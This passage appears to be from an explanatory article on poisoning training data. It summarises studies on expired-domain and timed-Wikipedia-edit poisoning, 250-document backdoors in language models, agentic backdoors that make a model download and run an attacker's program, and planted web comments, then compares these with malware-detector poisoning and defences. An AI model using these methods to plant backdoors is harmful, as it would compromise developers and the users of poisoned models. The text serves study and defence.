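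In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues looked for ways an attacker could plant material in a web dataset.

One way to poison a dataset made up of links is to change the content at the linked addresses. LAION-400M consists of about 400 million web addresses of images, each with a caption. Its maintainers do not distribute the images, so each new user downloads them from the original sites. If a site's owner lets the domain name lapse, anyone can buy it and serve different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who compiled the list and the people who train on it see different content.

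"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports that 0.71% of LAION-400M's images were on expired domains. At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for about $60 a year. The researchers simulated an attack on their own copy by replacing 1,000 images (0.00025%) and training an image-recognition model on the result. The model misclassified a chosen image as intended 60% of the time. Images with suitable captions cost more to control, so the researchers allowed a budget of $1,000 for this attack.

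The other way works on datasets built from scheduled copies of a site that anyone can edit. At the time of the study, English Wikipedia published a full copy twice a month. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but the copy keeps whatever was on the page when the copying software reached it. The software went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so the researchers could usually predict, to within about half an hour, when it would reach a given article. About a third of undone edits had stayed up for over an hour, so an attacker had a fair chance of getting a timed edit into the copy.

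Carlini and colleagues estimated that timed edits could reach 6.5% of the articles in English Wikipedia and a median of 8.2% in the Wikipedias of about 35 other languages. They made no edits, and they expect that editing limits and bans would keep a real attacker well below these figures.

The $60 estimate no longer applies to everyone who downloads LAION-400M. After the researchers contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, added a hash of each image. The researchers also gave the most popular download program an option to check the hashes and discard images that have changed. People who don't use the option are still exposed. Three large datasets released after the study first appeared, including Falcon RefinedWeb, had no such hashes.

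Checking hashes also discards good data. Of 3.3 million images in an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Most of the others had probably just changed size or format. Carlini and colleagues also warned Wikipedia and suggested copying articles in random order or holding each copy back until editors had reviewed it. They do not report that Wikipedia did either.

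### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a backdoor depends on the share of the training data that is planted or on the number of planted documents. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute collaborated on the study.

The researchers trained language models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each model got about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every setup three times, for a total of 72 models.

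The tested backdoor was very simple. Each planted document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, a share more than 20 times smaller.

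Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that adapts a finished model to a task. They taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when it saw a trigger. The attack needed between 50 and 90 planted examples to work more than 80% of the time, whether the fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples or 100,000. According to a formula they fitted to the results, an attacker would need only about five more planted examples for the larger set, but they caution that other formulas could fit the same data.

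Further training on just 50 to 100 examples of the correct behaviour greatly reduced the German backdoor's success in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and similar training almost eliminated it in another model. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the number of poisoned documents needed will stay fixed for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

### Follow-up studies in 2026

Later work also suggests that the number of planted examples matters, but the number needed varies widely. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 attempts to fine-tune one model to secretly call other software. No attempt succeeded with fewer than 750 planted examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. The number of ordinary examples varied by only a factor of four, so this is a narrower test than the one on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

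Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more dangerous behaviour, in which a model issues a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of partly poisoned web text, then trained them further, on clean data, to use a computer.

About 500,000 planted documents made up 0.1% of the training text. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, it did so for 10.5% of prompts. In a single run with the rare string and only 2,500 planted documents, the rate was 1.4%.

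Ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment had only a slight effect, so 250 documents is not a general threshold. This doesn't contradict the finding of Souly and colleagues, because Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed and could not separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the text.

The share of poisoned data does seem to matter when an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that a model's performance on clean text declines roughly as a power of the poisoning rate. In the laboratory studies of malware detectors, general damage also took far more planted files than a targeted attack.

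### A pass rate for web comments

An attacker still has to get 250 documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than the number of documents. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often text in a website's comment section would get into the training data, which is the web equivalent of a malware vendor's pass rate.

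Researchers examined about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced real comments in the archived pages with planted text and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, a public training dataset. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters for language and quality kept 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% for pages chosen at random, so an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to plant 250 documents.

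This estimate counts every page without comments as a failed attempt. An attacker who skipped those pages would succeed about 4% of the time and need about 6,300 comments. But Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live sites, so their estimate doesn't account for moderators and spam filters.

Removing duplicates made no difference to the planted comments, probably because each was on a different page. For malware, the same step could remove nearly all of an attacker's near-copies.

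### Point by point

| | Web data for language models | Files for malware detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the data | Dataset maintainers and model developers, some of whom publish their filters | Vendors, mostly by unpublished rules |
| Labels | None for ordinary web text; captions for images | Malicious or benign, assigned by engines, other software or analysts |
| Whether the source is expected to be hostile | Usually not; filters mainly remove poor-quality text | Yes for malware, less so for goodware |
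| Retraining | Pretraining from scratch is costly and infrequent | As often as daily |
| Checking contents by hash | Possible for images that should not change, and some datasets support it | Routine, because vendors identify files by hash |
| Attacks in the wild | Carlini and colleagues searched two image datasets and found no expired-domain attacks | Crafted files caused false detections in 2012 and 2013, but no public case shows a changed model |

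Carlini and colleagues searched for real attacks on web data by looking for domains that had changed hands and were serving different images. In one dataset they found a single match, a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements. Their search could not have found poisoned text or attacks that used other methods.

Language models are easier to poison in one respect, because their training text has no separate labels. A model learns to continue text, so a planted document can contain both the trigger and the response the attacker wants, whereas someone who uploads a program to VirusTotal cannot choose its label. Split-view poisoning falls between the two, because the attacker chooses the image but cannot change its caption.

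Hash checks also protect less against crafted programs than against swapped web images. A matching hash shows that an image has not changed since the maintainers recorded the hash, which stops an attacker who later buys the domain from substituting another image. A crafted program usually stays the same after it is uploaded, so its hash will match even though an attacker planted the file.

### Whether a fixed number of files could poison a malware detector

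The fixed-number result could carry over to malware detectors only if the attacker's pattern stays rare as the training set grows. If the attacker plants m files with the pattern, and a fraction r of the M ordinary malicious files also have it, the planted files make up m/(m + rM) of the files with the pattern.

The trigger phrase in a language-model experiment rarely occurs in ordinary text, so r is close to zero and adding more text has little effect on how many planted examples an attacker needs. A pattern in program files may be more common. If one malicious file in 1,000 has it, an attacker who wants planted files to make up 90% of the files with the pattern needs 2,700 of them when M is 300,000 and 90,000 when M is 10 million, so the number grows in proportion to the training set. If one file in a million has it, the attacker needs only 3 and 90, though three files would probably be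 too few for a model to learn from.

The type of model may matter too. Many malware detectors consist of decision trees, which sort files through a series of yes-or-no tests on their features. A tree can hold a limited number of tests, and the training algorithm chooses those that most reduce errors across the whole training set. In a model trained on 600,000 files, a test that separates 100 planted files from the rest might reduce errors enough to be included. With 100 million files, other tests might all reduce errors more, so the share of planted files could matter even if they contain a pattern that no ordinary file has.

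Training adjusts a neural network after each small batch of examples. Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of these adjustments on planted data. Malware detectors built as neural networks learn in a similar way, so they are more likely than other detectors to match the language models, where a roughly fixed number of planted documents was enough regardless of the size of the training set. Their training may also use the same files several times, which would give each planted file more influence.

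A language model processes the trigger itself, whereas many malware detectors process only a fixed set of measurements of each file. These may not capture an unusual pattern, which could hinder an attacker. Class weighting could help an attacker, because a vendor may give extra weight to the smaller of a detector's two classes, malicious and benign. If a training set has nine malicious files for every benign one and the vendor gives both classes equal total weight, a planted benign file counts nine times as much as a malicious file.

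None of the seven laboratory studies of malware detectors described earlier settles the question for backdoors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) is slightly closer to malware detection than most language-model work, because its poisoned model also had to recognise "injections", presumably malicious instructions in text. The backdoor worked 1.7% of the time with 10 planted examples and every time with 25. But this test had only one run at each number and did not vary the amount of clean data.

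A direct test on malware would be fairly simple with a public dataset such as SOREL-20M. Researchers could plant 100 files in training sets of 200,000, two million and 20 million, then repeat the experiment with a fixed percentage of each set. If the backdoor worked equally well in all three sets with 100 files, vendors with very large training sets would have less protection than the size of those sets suggests. They would need to test both decision trees and neural networks, and both common and rare patterns.

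### Defences that transfer

Vendors that collect goodware from download sites could use the main defence against split-view poisoning, which is to record the hash of each file they check and compare later downloads with it. A site that was trustworthy last year may have a new owner, so an address on an old list does not show that a program is harmless. If the hash has changed, the vendor could examine the new version. Software changes often, so rejecting every changed file, as the image downloader does, would leave the vendor with an outdated benign class.

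Holding data back before training helps in both fields if someone corrects the mistakes in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimated that editors catch 50% of bad Wikipedia edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. A delay helps less when mistakes spread by copying, as they did with Panda's test file.

Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. Copying could weaken this defence too. Websites copy each other as antivirus vendors do, so developers would need to check that the sites are independent.

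Limits on how much data each source can contribute should work better for web datasets than for VirusTotal, at least against split-view poisoning. The attacker in that case has to buy domains, and the cheapest attack uses those with the most images per dollar. A limit on images per domain would force the attacker to buy more domains. Such a limit would do little against an attacker who posts comments across thousands of other people's sites.

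Removing near-copies is less useful for text than for programs, because it is easier to write many different documents than many different working programs. Hu and colleagues used a language model to write planted documents on 10,000 topics in 50 styles. Language model developers can also have a model rewrite the text before training, an option that vendors of malware detectors lack. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of planted false claims.

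*Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a defence that relies on models often learning planted examples more easily than ordinary ones. The defender deliberately trains a model to have a strong backdoor, uses it to find the examples it fits unusually well, and removes them before training the final model. A malware vendor could try this, but the method might also remove ordinary files that are easy to learn, such as the millions of similar copies of berbew. The vendor would probably have to remove near-copies first, or apply the method only to the benign class.

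If filtering fails, other layers of protection can still limit the damage. Antivirus products monitor what a program does after the model has classified it as safe. Hu and colleagues recommend similar protections for language models that operate computers, such as running commands in a sandbox and asking a person to approve risky ones.

Malware vendors could also estimate a pass rate as Graf and colleagues did. A vendor could submit its own harmless test files through each intake channel, record how many reached the training set, and delete them before training. Graf and colleagues could estimate the rate from outside because the filters for Dolma 3 are public, but only the vendor can do so for a commercial malware detector.
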